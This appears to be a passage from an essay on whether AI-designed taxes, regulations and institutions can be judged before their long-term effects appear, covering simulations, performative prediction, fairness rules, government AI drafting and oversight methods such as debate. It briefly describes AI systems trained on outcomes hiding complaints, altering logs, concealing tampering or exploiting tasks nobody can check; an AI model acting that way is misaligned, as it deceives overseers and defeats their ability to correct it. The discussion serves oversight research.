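National taxes are harder to judge than preschool places because a government usually cannot apply a different tax law to half its companies. Suppose the finance ministry in the earlier example lets companies deduct the full cost of new machinery. Companies that normally buy 100 machines a year buy 120 in the first year and 80 in the second, because they have only brought purchases forward. Investment rises 20 per cent in the first year, but the total over two years is unchanged.

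A simulation seems to avoid this problem, since it can run through years of results in minutes. In 2020, researchers at the software company Salesforce introduced the AI Economist, an early attempt to have AI design taxes using a simulation. Simulated workers with different skill levels gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses to earn money in a small computer-game world. Another AI system, the planner, set a tax rate for each income bracket and divided the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learned by trial and error to get the most income for their effort, while the planner learned which taxes produced the best overall result.

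The researchers scored the planner on productivity multiplied by equality, so it could not score well by making everyone equally poor or letting one worker earn everything. Its taxes scored better in the simulation than several alternatives, including one based on a standard economic formula. The workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which the planner had to handle.

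Because the score covered the workers' whole simulated lives, a tax that did damage late in those lives would have scored badly. But the simulation had no schools, companies, elections or foreign countries. A real tax can discourage people from training for a profession or persuade a company to move abroad, and these effects may take years to appear. Training in the simulation could not teach the planner to avoid harms that could not happen there. In Athey and colleagues' terms, the weakness was comparability, because nobody knew whether real workers would respond as the simulated ones did.

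The *LLM Economist*, from 2025, replaced the game's workers with language models. Each model plays a person with an income and background based on US census data, and decides how much to work. Another language model proposes changes to tax rates based on the US income brackets. This brings the simulation closer to a real tax system, and the workers can have more varied motives. But a language model that plays a 50-year-old electrician may only repeat what people commonly write about taxes. Researchers could check this only by comparing its choices with what electricians did after real tax changes, including several years later.

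### Forecasting a trial and forecasting the next twenty years

AI systems can also forecast the results of experiments without simulating an economy. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to predict the outcomes of many American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects, even for unpublished studies that it could not have seen in training. However, survey experiments usually measure people's opinions soon after showing them a message, so they provide little evidence about a policy's effects over twenty years.

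Forecasting a trial's early result more accurately may barely improve the forecast of its later one. In the school example, if an AI system's prediction of the gain in test scores were off by 0.05 standard deviations, that would add an error of only half a percentage point to its earnings forecast. The unmeasured loss of cooperation lowered earnings by three percentage points. Even a system that predicted the test scores perfectly would therefore forecast a 2 per cent rise in earnings instead of the actual 1 per cent fall.

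To forecast the long-term result, the system also has to predict causal pathways that the trial does not measure and conditions that do not exist yet. Someone forecasting the effects of Moving to Opportunity in 1994 could have been right about adults' earnings and missed the gains to young children. Testing current models on this question would be easy but uninformative, because the answer has been public since 2016 and is probably in their training data.

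A fair test must use long-term outcomes that nobody knows yet. The Tennessee children were four in 2009 or 2010, and researchers at Vanderbilt University have followed them through high school. A developer could now publish its model's forecast of the programme's effect on their earnings at 30, but it could not check the forecast's accuracy until the mid-2030s.

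## Institutional designs that change how people behave

An institution's effects change as the people who live under it learn its rules and adjust their behavior, so much of the harm it can do depends on how they respond. A housing voucher, by contrast, works in much the same way however closely a family has studied the rules behind it.

Suppose the AI-drafted rules for the online-lending regulator let inspectors examine every lender's accounts on the last day of each quarter. In the first year, the inspectors see the accounts as they are. By the fifth, some lenders have learned to sell their worst loans to a friendly company the day before an inspection and buy them back the day after, so the inspectors miss those loans even though the rules haven't changed.

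Rules also affect who takes part. A market might have 100 lenders, 10 of them reckless, and rules that let new firms open with very little money of their own. If 60 more firms enter over five years and 40 of them are reckless, the reckless share rises from 10 to 31 per cent even though no firm has changed its behaviour.

### Old data and new rules

Anyone who designs an institution has to predict how people will react to it, usually from records of how people behaved under earlier rules. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas explained why such predictions can fail, an argument now called the Lucas critique. People take the current policy into account when they make decisions, so a relation estimated under one policy may disappear under another.

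In a simple example, workers agree their wages a year ahead, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap and firms hire more people:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2 per cent for decades and everyone expects it to stay there. In the occasional years when it reached 4 per cent, unemployment fell from 5 to 4 per cent. An analyst with these records might advise the government to keep inflation at 4 per cent permanently. But workers would come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and unemployment would return to 5 per cent. The records were accurate, but the pattern in them would disappear once the government based its policy on it.

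Lucas's critique also applies to an AI system trained on such records, and more records from the same period would not solve the problem. Economists who follow Lucas try to model what people want and what constrains them, hoping that these change less than behaviour does. How far a particular relation will shift is still an empirical question, and some habits survive many changes in the law.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

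Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Some performative predictions help to make themselves true, while others make themselves false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example of the second kind, a medical forecast that leads doctors to prevent the illness it predicted.

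Suppose an AI system forecasts the share of borrowers in a town who will default. Lenders charge more where the forecast is high, and the extra cost pushes more people into default:

actual default rate = 4% + (0.5 × forecast)

In a hypothetical loan market, 4 per cent of borrowers default when no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast of 4 per cent raises the default rate to 6 per cent. The developers retrain the system on the new data, it forecasts 6 per cent, and the default rate rises to 7 per cent. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 8 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining on the data that the forecast produces no longer changes the forecast. They also work out when retraining will reach such a point. In this example it does because each extra percentage point in the forecast adds only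 half a point to the default rate. If it added more than one point, the forecasts would keep climbing.

At 8 per cent, a reviewer who compared the forecasts with the outcomes would find no error. But the forecast causes half of the defaults, and she could discover this only by finding out how many would happen without it.

### A lending rule that looks fair on the first day

A bank can follow a rule that anyone can verify as fair when it takes effect, and the rule can still lower a group's credit scores over the following years. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a borrower's credit score determines the chance of repayment, ρ. Repaying a loan raises the score by c₊, while defaulting changes it by a negative amount, c₋. The expected change for someone who receives a loan is:

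Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

People who are refused a loan keep their score. The average change for a whole group is therefore:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan.

In this invented example, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan helps a borrower on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 80 per cent. Group A is poorer than group B.

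| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Average change in score per loan | Bank's average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 70% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | −60 | −2.0 |

If the bank simply maximises its profit, it lends to 20 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, and group A's average score rises by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-seeking bank never lowers a group's average score if it is more cautious than the borrower needs to be. They consider this condition realistic because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest.

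Now a regulator requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate, a standard known as demographic parity. The bank looks for the most profitable common rate. If group A makes up less than a fifth of the population, turning away good customers in group B would cost the bank more than making bad loans to group A. It therefore lends to 70 per cent of each group, and group A's average score changes by:

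(0.2 × 52.5) + (0.2 × 7.5) + (0.3 × −60) = −6

An auditor who compared lending rates on the first day would find 70 per cent for both groups and approve. The harm appears only when borrowers start to default.

The same requirement helps group A if the group makes up between a fifth and a half of the population. The most profitable common rate is then 40 per cent, and group A's average score rises by 12 points, more than it would without the requirement. Whether the rule helps or harms the group therefore depends on the group's size, which the rule does not mention.

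In general, demographic parity does this harm under two conditions. First, lending to group A at the rate the bank would freely choose for group B must lower group A's average score. In the example, any rate above 60 per cent does this. Second, group A must be a small enough part of the population for the bank to choose such a rate.

Another standard, equality of opportunity, requires equal lending rates among the people who would repay. In the example, this rule harms group A only if the group makes up less than about 14 per cent of the population, so it is the safer rule when the group's share is between 14 and 20 per cent. Liu and colleagues show that neither rule is always better. In some populations, equality of opportunity leads the bank to lend less to the poorer group than it would without the rule.

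A reviewer could have predicted the fall in scores if she had known how likely people were to repay and had asked how defaults would affect their scores. Liu and colleagues suggest making the lending rule account for this effect, by having the bank maximise the group's expected gain in scores while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to 40 per cent of group A if the limit allowed. But the rule is only as good as the prediction of who will repay. When the researchers tried their model on credit scores from 2003, the results agreed with the theory, but the researchers had to assume how much each repayment or default would change a score.

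In the model, there is also only one round of lending, and being refused a loan does a person no direct harm. If the bank has underestimated how reliably group A repays, a rule that increases its lending is more likely to help. The theory therefore gives no reason to reject fairness rules in general.

Later researchers designed training methods that account for delayed effects. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), a developer sets a limit on delayed harm, and the training method looks for the most accurate model that stays within it. The method learns from records of what happened to people under an earlier model, so someone must have used that model long enough to see its effects. Those records may also be a poor guide if borrowers behave differently under the new model, a problem known as the Lucas critique.

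### Rules designed by AI and tested on people

A few researchers have let AI design rules and then observed how real people behaved under them, though only briefly. The best-known experiment, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), used an online investment game with groups of four. In each of ten rounds, players received unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to keep and how many to contribute to a public fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule divided it among the players.

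The researchers first measured how much people contributed under three human-designed rules. The "strict egalitarian" rule divides the fund equally, the "libertarian" rule pays people in proportion to what they put in, and the "liberal egalitarian" rule pays them in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in. Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, two players have 4 each and contribute them all, and a fourth has 4 and contributes nothing. The 13 coins in the fund become 20.8.

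| Player | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 10, gives 5 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Has 4, gives 4 (each of two) | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Has 4, gives 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player got back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and contributions fell over the rounds. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that people would vote for. The AI's rule partly made up for unequal starting wealth and paid little to players who contributed little. It won a majority of votes against the human-designed alternatives.

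A related method, *HCMD-zero* (2022), learned its rule with fewer assumptions about what makes a rule good. Four people again played for money, in three stages of ten rounds each. Their vote could decide which rule governed the third stage, so they had a reason to vote carefully. People preferred the AI's rule again.

These experiments improve on the AI Economist's simulated workers because real people responded to the rules and judged them after some experience. But the experience lasted minutes, and a player who found a weakness in round nine had only one round left to exploit it. The players in *HCMD-zero* also weren't told how the rule worked, whereas taxpayers can pay someone to read the tax law.

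The computer running the games also had a record of how many coins each player received, whereas a government has to find out how rich people are. If the richest player in the example could hide five of her ten coins, she would seem to have contributed everything, and the liberal egalitarian rule would pay her 6.9 coins instead of 4.2. Over twenty years, many people would learn to hide their wealth, and some might move it abroad. The players could do neither, so their votes provide no evidence about whether the AI's rule would keep working if people could.

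### What governments do with AI now

Governments are already using AI without waiting for longer experiments. In January 2026, ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published.

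At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff could do the rest, which one employee understood to mean proofreading. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would actually become law. Staff could notice that omission at once, but a wrong prediction of how railway companies will respond to a rule is much harder to find by proofreading. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

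An AI-drafted rule still has to go to a White House office for review, and the public can normally comment on it. ProPublica reported no plan to track how these rules perform over the years. In October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, an agency that advises on government procedure, began studying how agencies handle public comments, including with algorithmic tools. According to Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026), the study concerns how rules are made, so it will not show how they perform.

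Courts provide another check. Former federal officials have warned that judges may overturn rules written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). In one case, government staff asked ChatGPT whether hundreds of research grants related to diversity, then used its answers to cancel more than 1,400 (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). A federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026. People had formally made the decisions, but the court could see from the record, within about a year, that they had adopted the chatbot's answers wholesale. A well-reasoned rule whose bad effects appeared only in its tenth year would probably survive such a case.

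The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* reports that Dubai's ruler said in April 2025 that AI would help write the country's laws and speed up legislation by as much as 70 per cent. A government white paper followed in January 2026. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a "digital twin" of the whole legal system that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. People would make the decision at every critical point.

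The plan includes more follow-up than the American one. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, the system would monitor each new law's impact in real time against defined measures, so that officials could adjust it. The system would also prioritize coherent law over faster law. Such monitoring could help officials fix problems sooner once they are visible. But it would miss harm that the measures don't cover, and early figures can mislead, as they did in Tennessee. The published descriptions do not commit the government to evaluating a law after five or ten years.

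Much of this system does not exist yet. In September 2026, the UAE's cabinet started using 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). But in November, the minister responsible, Maryam Al Hammadi, described the wider system as still in development. She also called for testing legislative options in practice before adopting them, according to WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026).

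Some governments use AI for a narrower job. Deloitte describes a pilot in Virginia that scans the state's laws and regulations for contradictions and redundant rules. Inspection suits this job well because contradictions are hidden defects.

### Human designers rarely have better evidence

Most human-designed institutions also took effect without a trial. The US Constitution, for example, originally gave each presidential elector two votes and made the runner-up vice-president. Its framers had not planned for organised parties. In 1800, Thomas Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, each received 73 votes, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. If people accept an untested constitution from a committee, it seems unfair to demand decades of evidence from an AI system.

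One reply is that people seldom rely on an institution's original design for long. In 1804, for example, the US states ratified an amendment that separated the votes for president and vice-president but left most of the Constitution unchanged. Many institutions have changed this way, one clause at a time, so people have decades of experience with the parts that remain. There is no such evidence for a regulator that an AI system drafts from scratch, even if every clause resembles one that works elsewhere.

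This is a reason to prefer small changes, whether people or AI systems write them. An AI system can draft a one-clause amendment, and governments sometimes rewrite much of their law at once without AI. The UAE had updated 90 per cent of its federal legislation before its AI system was ready, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

Small amendments can also make things worse, even when each one suits how people currently behave. A town might run a market and adjust its size each year to suit the number of farmers who came. With s stalls and f farmers, the market brings the town s × f pounds and costs s²/2 pounds to run, so the best size for a given number of farmers is s = f. But a smaller market attracts fewer farmers, with f always equal to 0.8 × s. At 100 stalls, 80 farmers come, so the council cuts the market to 80 stalls. Then 64 farmers come, and it cuts again. The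 net benefit falls from £3,000 to £1,920 and keeps falling towards zero.

Each cut is correct for the farmers who came that year, but the market shrinks towards the worst possible size. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that such repeated adjustment can settle on the worst choice available. To avoid this, the council would have to work out how many farmers a larger market would attract, which it cannot learn from its attendance records unless the market has been larger before.

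People also learn less from amendments that come quickly. If a government normally takes 20 months to amend a law, a 70 per cent cut would reduce this to six. Where an amendment's effects take five years to appear, the government could make ten amendments in that time instead of three. If something then went wrong, officials would have to separate ten possible causes, and the companies affected would have been adapting to all of them.

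## Whether better reviewers can find late flaws in advance

When a government amends its laws faster than their effects appear, it learns little from the results. It could instead try to learn more before adoption by using stronger reviewers, probably AI systems or people working with them, who might notice today a fault that would otherwise show in ten years. AI agents have already found software security faults that people had missed for decades. Faults in taxes and institutions are harder to find in advance, because much of their harm depends on reactions that haven't happened yet.

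### Why checking might be easier than producing

Leike and Paul Christiano argue that judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. Leike's main example is a bug in a large program. A reviewer might never find the bug alone, but she can confirm it quickly if an AI system shows her the line that contains it and an input that triggers it. He hopes such help will let people use AI research as long as it has no flaws they could confirm once pointed out.

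People can confirm some late flaws in advance once a reviewer points them out, but not all. If an AI reviewer warns that the counter in a billing program will overflow in ten years, an engineer can confirm it with a little arithmetic. If it warns that companies will respond to a tax by moving abroad, an official may find the warning plausible but has no way to confirm it.

Christiano's examples come from many fields. He thinks it is much easier to recognise a good graphics chip than to build one, at least for someone who can run experiments on it, and that the same is true of software for someone who can use it. He adds that readers of machine learning papers may need independent replications. These examples are convincing, but in each the reviewer has evidence from using or repeating the work, so they give less support to the idea that a panel can judge a ten-year research plan on paper.

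Checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. Leike mentions that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. An author can also keep to methods she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author chose. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, although the proof contained everything they needed to find it.

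### An air conditioner with one hose

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks checking is much harder than Christiano believes. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most of the goods in his house have faults the makers could have fixed at a price he would gladly have paid. He did not know what to look for when he bought the goods, so the makers had little reason to fix the faults. He expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI systems.

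One of his examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. The machine uses air from the room to carry its waste heat out of the window, so warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A second hose would let the machine use outdoor air instead. People keep buying the single-hose design, and the official efficiency rating barely reflects the problem. According to *Preregistration*, Wentworth's published plan for testing the machine, the rating gives 80 per cent of its weight to conditions in which outdoor air is only 1.6°C warmer than indoor air, so hardly any heat leaks in.

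Wentworth attached a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner and hung thermometers around the room. He had predicted that the gap between outdoor and indoor temperatures would be at least 50 per cent larger with two hoses, and Christiano had predicted 33 to 43 per cent. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that both predictions were wrong.

| Measure | One hose | Two hoses |
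|---|---|---|
| Outdoor minus indoor temperature, low fan | 11.4°C | 12.6°C |
| Outdoor minus indoor temperature, high fan | 10.4°C | 12.3°C |
| Cooling compared with the machine switched off, high fan | 1.4°C | 2.8°C |

The second hose improved the result by only 10 to 19 per cent on the measure Wentworth had chosen in advance. But the room was 7.3°C cooler than the air outside even with the air conditioner off, perhaps because neighbouring rooms kept it cool. The second hose doubled the cooling when he compared each test with the room's temperature without air conditioning. He warns readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he chose it after seeing the data.

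Christiano had estimated that the single hose caused a loss of 25 to 30 per cent. He also pointed out that buying guides already explained the problem and that many people may prefer a machine that is easier to set up. An engineer who had designed other consumer products objected that the single-hose machine had made the room comfortable, which is why people buy one, and that anyone who wants two hoses can buy them. Wentworth replied that a spare hose costs at most $20, while the machine costs $300 to $500.

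The example is therefore weak evidence that buyers are making a mistake, but better evidence of how hard checking can be. Wentworth had advantages that a reviewer of a new tax lacks: he suspected this exact fault, owned the machine and could test it in an afternoon. Even so, he apparently chose a measure that mostly missed the fault.

Reviewers can partly protect themselves by rejecting work they cannot follow or asking for a simpler version, which helps when they know they are confused. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post thinks the dangerous case is a reviewer who is confident and wrong, but expects this to be rare with a good reviewer.

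### A tax bill under debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the system that convinces the judge. An audience member at Leike's talk described an everyday version, in which an outsider who can't understand either of two physicists gets them to argue with each other.

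Suppose the finance ministry's AI-drafted bill on machinery runs to 200 pages. One AI system defends the claim that the bill will raise investment at an acceptable cost, and another disputes that claim. The critic argues that two companies will be able to deduct the cost of the same machine. The defender replies that clause 9 forbids this when a company sells a machine to a business it controls. The critic then cites clause 2, which defines control as owning more than half of the shares. A company could therefore sell its machines to a business it owns exactly half of, and both could deduct the cost. The official acting as judge reads the two clauses, agrees with the critic and sends the bill back.

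The judge did not have to read the other pages because the debate narrowed the dispute to the point that mattered. If the defender's case has 1,000 steps, the two systems can repeatedly halve the disputed part, with the critic choosing which half to reject each time. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check. A false claim should be harder to defend than a true one because the critic needs to find only one bad step.

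The ministry closes the loophole and the debate resumes. The critic now argues that companies will only bring forward purchases they would have made anyway. Suppose companies buy 20 extra machines in the first year, and the bill is worth its cost if at least 6 of those are machines they would never have bought without it. The defender cites an earlier tax change in which half of the extra purchases would never have happened otherwise, which would mean 10 machines here. The critic cites another in which the share was only a tenth, which would mean 2. Both citations are accurate, so the official has to decide which tax change the new one will resemble, and the text of the bill can't settle that.

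### Dividing the question

Officials could instead use task decomposition, splitting the decision into smaller questions about loopholes, lost revenue and companies' likely purchases, and asking an AI assistant to help with each. Leike describes a version with several levels. People judge the easiest tasks alone and train assistants on them. Those assistants help people judge harder tasks and train better assistants for still harder ones.

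Leike acknowledges that people may not know when to trust an assistant whose work they cannot check directly. An assistant might learn to recognise tasks that nobody can check and exploit them. Wentworth, who is more pessimistic, thinks that in every act of delegation, the person delegating does not know what to look for, and that adding more levels of delegation repeats this weakness.

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, have two doubts about debate and decomposition. One is that existing methods assume a single person can judge each small question correctly, but some of these questions will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how closely the machinery tax resembles an older one. Splitting the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how far this holds for alignment research, and it may be just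 as open for tax policy.

Their other doubt is about combining correlated answers, the same problem as with the ten safety studies that relied on one theory. For example, forecasts of the tax's revenue and of its effect on investment may both assume that company accounts are honest, and both would fail if they aren't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a safety engineering technique in which analysts map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but the map can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

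### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

To test whether AI help makes people better reviewers, researchers need tasks that are hard to judge but have known answers. Leike recommends creating such tasks by planting flaws. Researchers take a real answer from an AI system and make a second version with a subtle mistake. They show each reviewer one version at random, give some reviewers AI help, and count how many find the mistake.

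In an early experiment by Leike and colleagues, AI-written criticisms of summaries helped people find more flaws in them, whether the summaries were written by AI systems, by people, or by people who had deliberately hidden a mistake. Leike described the effect as still rather small. People at his talk also saw weaknesses in the method. An AI assistant might detect that somebody had altered the text without identifying what was wrong with it. It might also recognise a planted mistake because a similar system had planted it, and that ability would not help it find natural mistakes.

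The researchers knew the right answer when the reviewers gave theirs. That is possible with hidden defects, and researchers could easily extend the test to some defects that take years to cause harm. For example, they could give a billing program a counter that overflows after ten years and see whether reviewers find it. They could not test in the same way whether reviewers can foresee harmful reactions to a tax, because nobody knows in advance how companies will react.

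Another kind of test uses problems that only experts can judge on their own. Researchers give non-experts AI help and compare their verdicts with the experts'. For the late effects of a constitution, however, there may be no experts whose verdicts are reliable enough to use as the standard.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research that scientists completed after the systems' training data ended. Researchers could test reviewers the same way on policies whose long-term results came out recently, but they would need many policies. If half of the policies had succeeded, a reviewer who guessed would be right about half the time, and researchers would need almost 200 policies to have an 80 per cent chance of telling that reviewer from one who was right 60 per cent of the time. Researchers could use more cases if they tested older AI systems, whose training data ended earlier,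 but those systems are weaker than the ones they want to know about.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

A result that arrives in ten years cannot guide the training of an AI system this year. Developers could therefore reward the system for good reasoning, regardless of the outcome. Christiano uses code to contrast this with training on outcomes. Developers could read the code and the system's explanation of its choices and rate them without running the code, or they could run it, monitor it and see what users report in the first hour.

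Besides being slow, training on outcomes rewards the system for anything that makes the reports look good, including hiding complaints or altering logs. Later penalties may only teach it to hide the tampering better, as with the hypothetical financial advisers. If developers reward the system only for its reasoning, it gains nothing from false reports.

However, judging only the reasoning can discard useful evidence and make an AI less capable. Christiano points out that running an engineer's code is extremely useful for evaluating it, especially when the engineer is better than the reviewer. Leike observes that developers can train a chess program without understanding its strategy, because the result of the game is enough. If they had rewarded only moves that made sense to them, they might have taught the program to avoid its best ones.

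Good reasoning can also lead to terrible results. A panel would probably have approved the argument for suppressing irregular heartbeats with encainide and flecainide, but patients died in a later trial of the drugs. An AI system trained only on the panel's ratings would have kept recommending them.

Developers could still use late results to correct the reviewers. After such a trial, a panel could decide that an argument based on heartbeats is no longer good enough, and rate all future advice by the new standard. Developers would still have to wait for the correction, but the system would have less incentive to manipulate the figures. It would still be trained on immediate approval, so it might learn to produce arguments that only seem good, as Wen and colleagues' language models did.

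### Forecasting how people will react

A perfect understanding of the present does not make the distant future predictable. Suppose the success of a tax depends on companies' habits, which drift a little every year. If the correlation between one year's habits and the next is ρ, and the changes are otherwise unpredictable, the correlation between today's habits and those t years from now is:

ρᵗ

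A reviewer who knew everything about companies today could not make a forecast with a higher correlation than this.

| Years ahead | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

In the earlier example of 16 versions, the late part of the chosen version improved only if the forecast's correlation with the truth was above 0.3. The best possible reviewer's forecast would stay above 0.3 for about 23 years if ρ were 0.95, 11 years if it were 0.9, and five years if it were 0.8.

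These values are invented, and real questions vary widely. Forecasters can predict fairly well how many 40-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because those people are already alive, but they cannot predict nearly as well which party will be in government. Reviewers should therefore be more useful for a pension rule that depends mainly on people's ages than for an emergency power that depends on who holds office.

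Current reviewers may also predict far less than is possible, in which case better ones could help a lot. NIH panels' scores for good grant applications correlated at only about 0.09 with later productivity. Some of the remaining variation was probably unpredictable, but nobody knows how much, so nobody knows how much an AI reviewer could add. AI systems' success at predicting survey experiments does little to answer this.

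Direct evidence about long forecasts is slow to collect. An AI system released this year cannot have a ten-year record, and developers will probably have replaced it by the time it does. Wentworth and Christiano's mistakes about the air conditioner also show that forecasters can be wrong about even an afternoon's test of ordinary physics because they misjudge what the test will measure. This mistake is even easier to make when forecasting that a tax will "work", because people would first have to agree on what to measure, when to measure it and what to compare it with.

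A good forecast can improve a decision even when it is uncertain. If an AI reviewer raises the estimated chance of widespread tax avoidance from 10 to 40 per cent, the ministry may choose a simpler tax. The official cannot confirm this warning as she could confirm the loophole in clause 2, so her trust in it should depend mostly on the reviewer's record with similar warnings.

### What a proof can settle

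Formal proof is the strongest check available before use. Engineers state a property, such as "no two invoices ever have the same number", in a precise language, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program has that property. The proof covers every possible input, including those that will first occur in ten years, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. A proof can therefore rule out some late flaws before anyone uses the program. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith names formal methods, alongside experiments, as a way to make alignment research easier to evaluate.

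The main limitation is that "you can only verify what you have specified," according to *W13 Review*, a set of University of Waterloo course slides. The slides also quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who once warned users about bugs in some code because he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

For example, engineers at the payments company could prove that its refund function always returns the amount paid minus 2 per cent. If the company then raised its fee to 3 per cent, the proof would still be valid, but the function would pay out too much. The engineers would need to prove instead that the function always subtracts the current fee. That property is easy to state once somebody thinks of it, but Wentworth argues that for most software, writing down everything the program should do takes at least as much work as writing the program, and that people often do not know what they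 want well enough to try.

In his more extreme example, an AI system gives him a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him. Every step may be valid, but the proof has to start from assumptions about what he values, and he does not understand his own values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right.

Proofs about policies can have the same weakness. A bank could prove that its lending rule approves the same share of applicants from two groups, which would satisfy a regulator who had asked for equal approval rates. In the earlier lending example, a rule with that property lowered the poorer group's average credit score by six points. The bank could also prove that the group's average score will not fall, but only by assuming how many borrowers will repay.

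## Pilots, staged adoption and waiting

A bank can estimate how many borrowers will repay by first lending to a few hundred people. Similarly, a ministry can try a new benefit rule in one region, and a company can give new software to one office. Such a pilot is a longer form of inspection, because most people do not rely on the output until the pilot ends. It can show how borrowers or claimants behave, which a reviewer can only guess. But it cannot show harm that takes longer to appear than the pilot lasts, and while it runs, everyone outside it goes without an output that may be good.

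### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge argued that attempts to control a technology tend to come too early or too late. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what effects it will have. By the time people know the effects, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not foresee the air pollution it would cause. Now that the pollution is obvious, the car is very hard to change.

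Collingridge thought reliable forecasts about new technology were impossible, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes could be found quickly and cheaply and repaired at little cost. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. He also wanted people to keep monitoring technologies they already relied on. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI and notes that he did not consider it insurmountable.

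The second half of the dilemma is now usually called lock-in. People are locked in when they keep using something mainly because replacing it has become too difficult, even if they would not choose it again. One cause is that other systems come to depend on it. If forty programs read the files that a payments system produces, engineers who replace the system may have to change all forty. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists other causes, including money already spent, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others. Lost skills are also a cause, because a company that dismisses the engineers who ran its old system may be unable to go back to it.

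Vested interests can be just as strong. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people adjust their behaviour around a technology and then defend it. Companies that built factories because of a tax break will lobby to keep it, even if a study later finds that it wasted money.

If a review misses a flaw, the flaw becomes harder to correct the longer it takes to appear, because lock-in has more time to develop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that people who wait for better information before intervening in a complex system may act too late for the intervention to work.

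### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that it can make sense to delay a choice that is hard to reverse, because keeping the choice open has a value of its own. A landowner who preserves a forest this year can still build on the land next year, but building now would destroy the forest permanently. If better information about the forest's worth will arrive by next year, comparing average costs and benefits today understates the case for waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, including himself, have relied on such averages.

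Suppose an output has an uncertain net value v, and people can reject it for a value of zero. Learning v before choosing is worth:

E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0)

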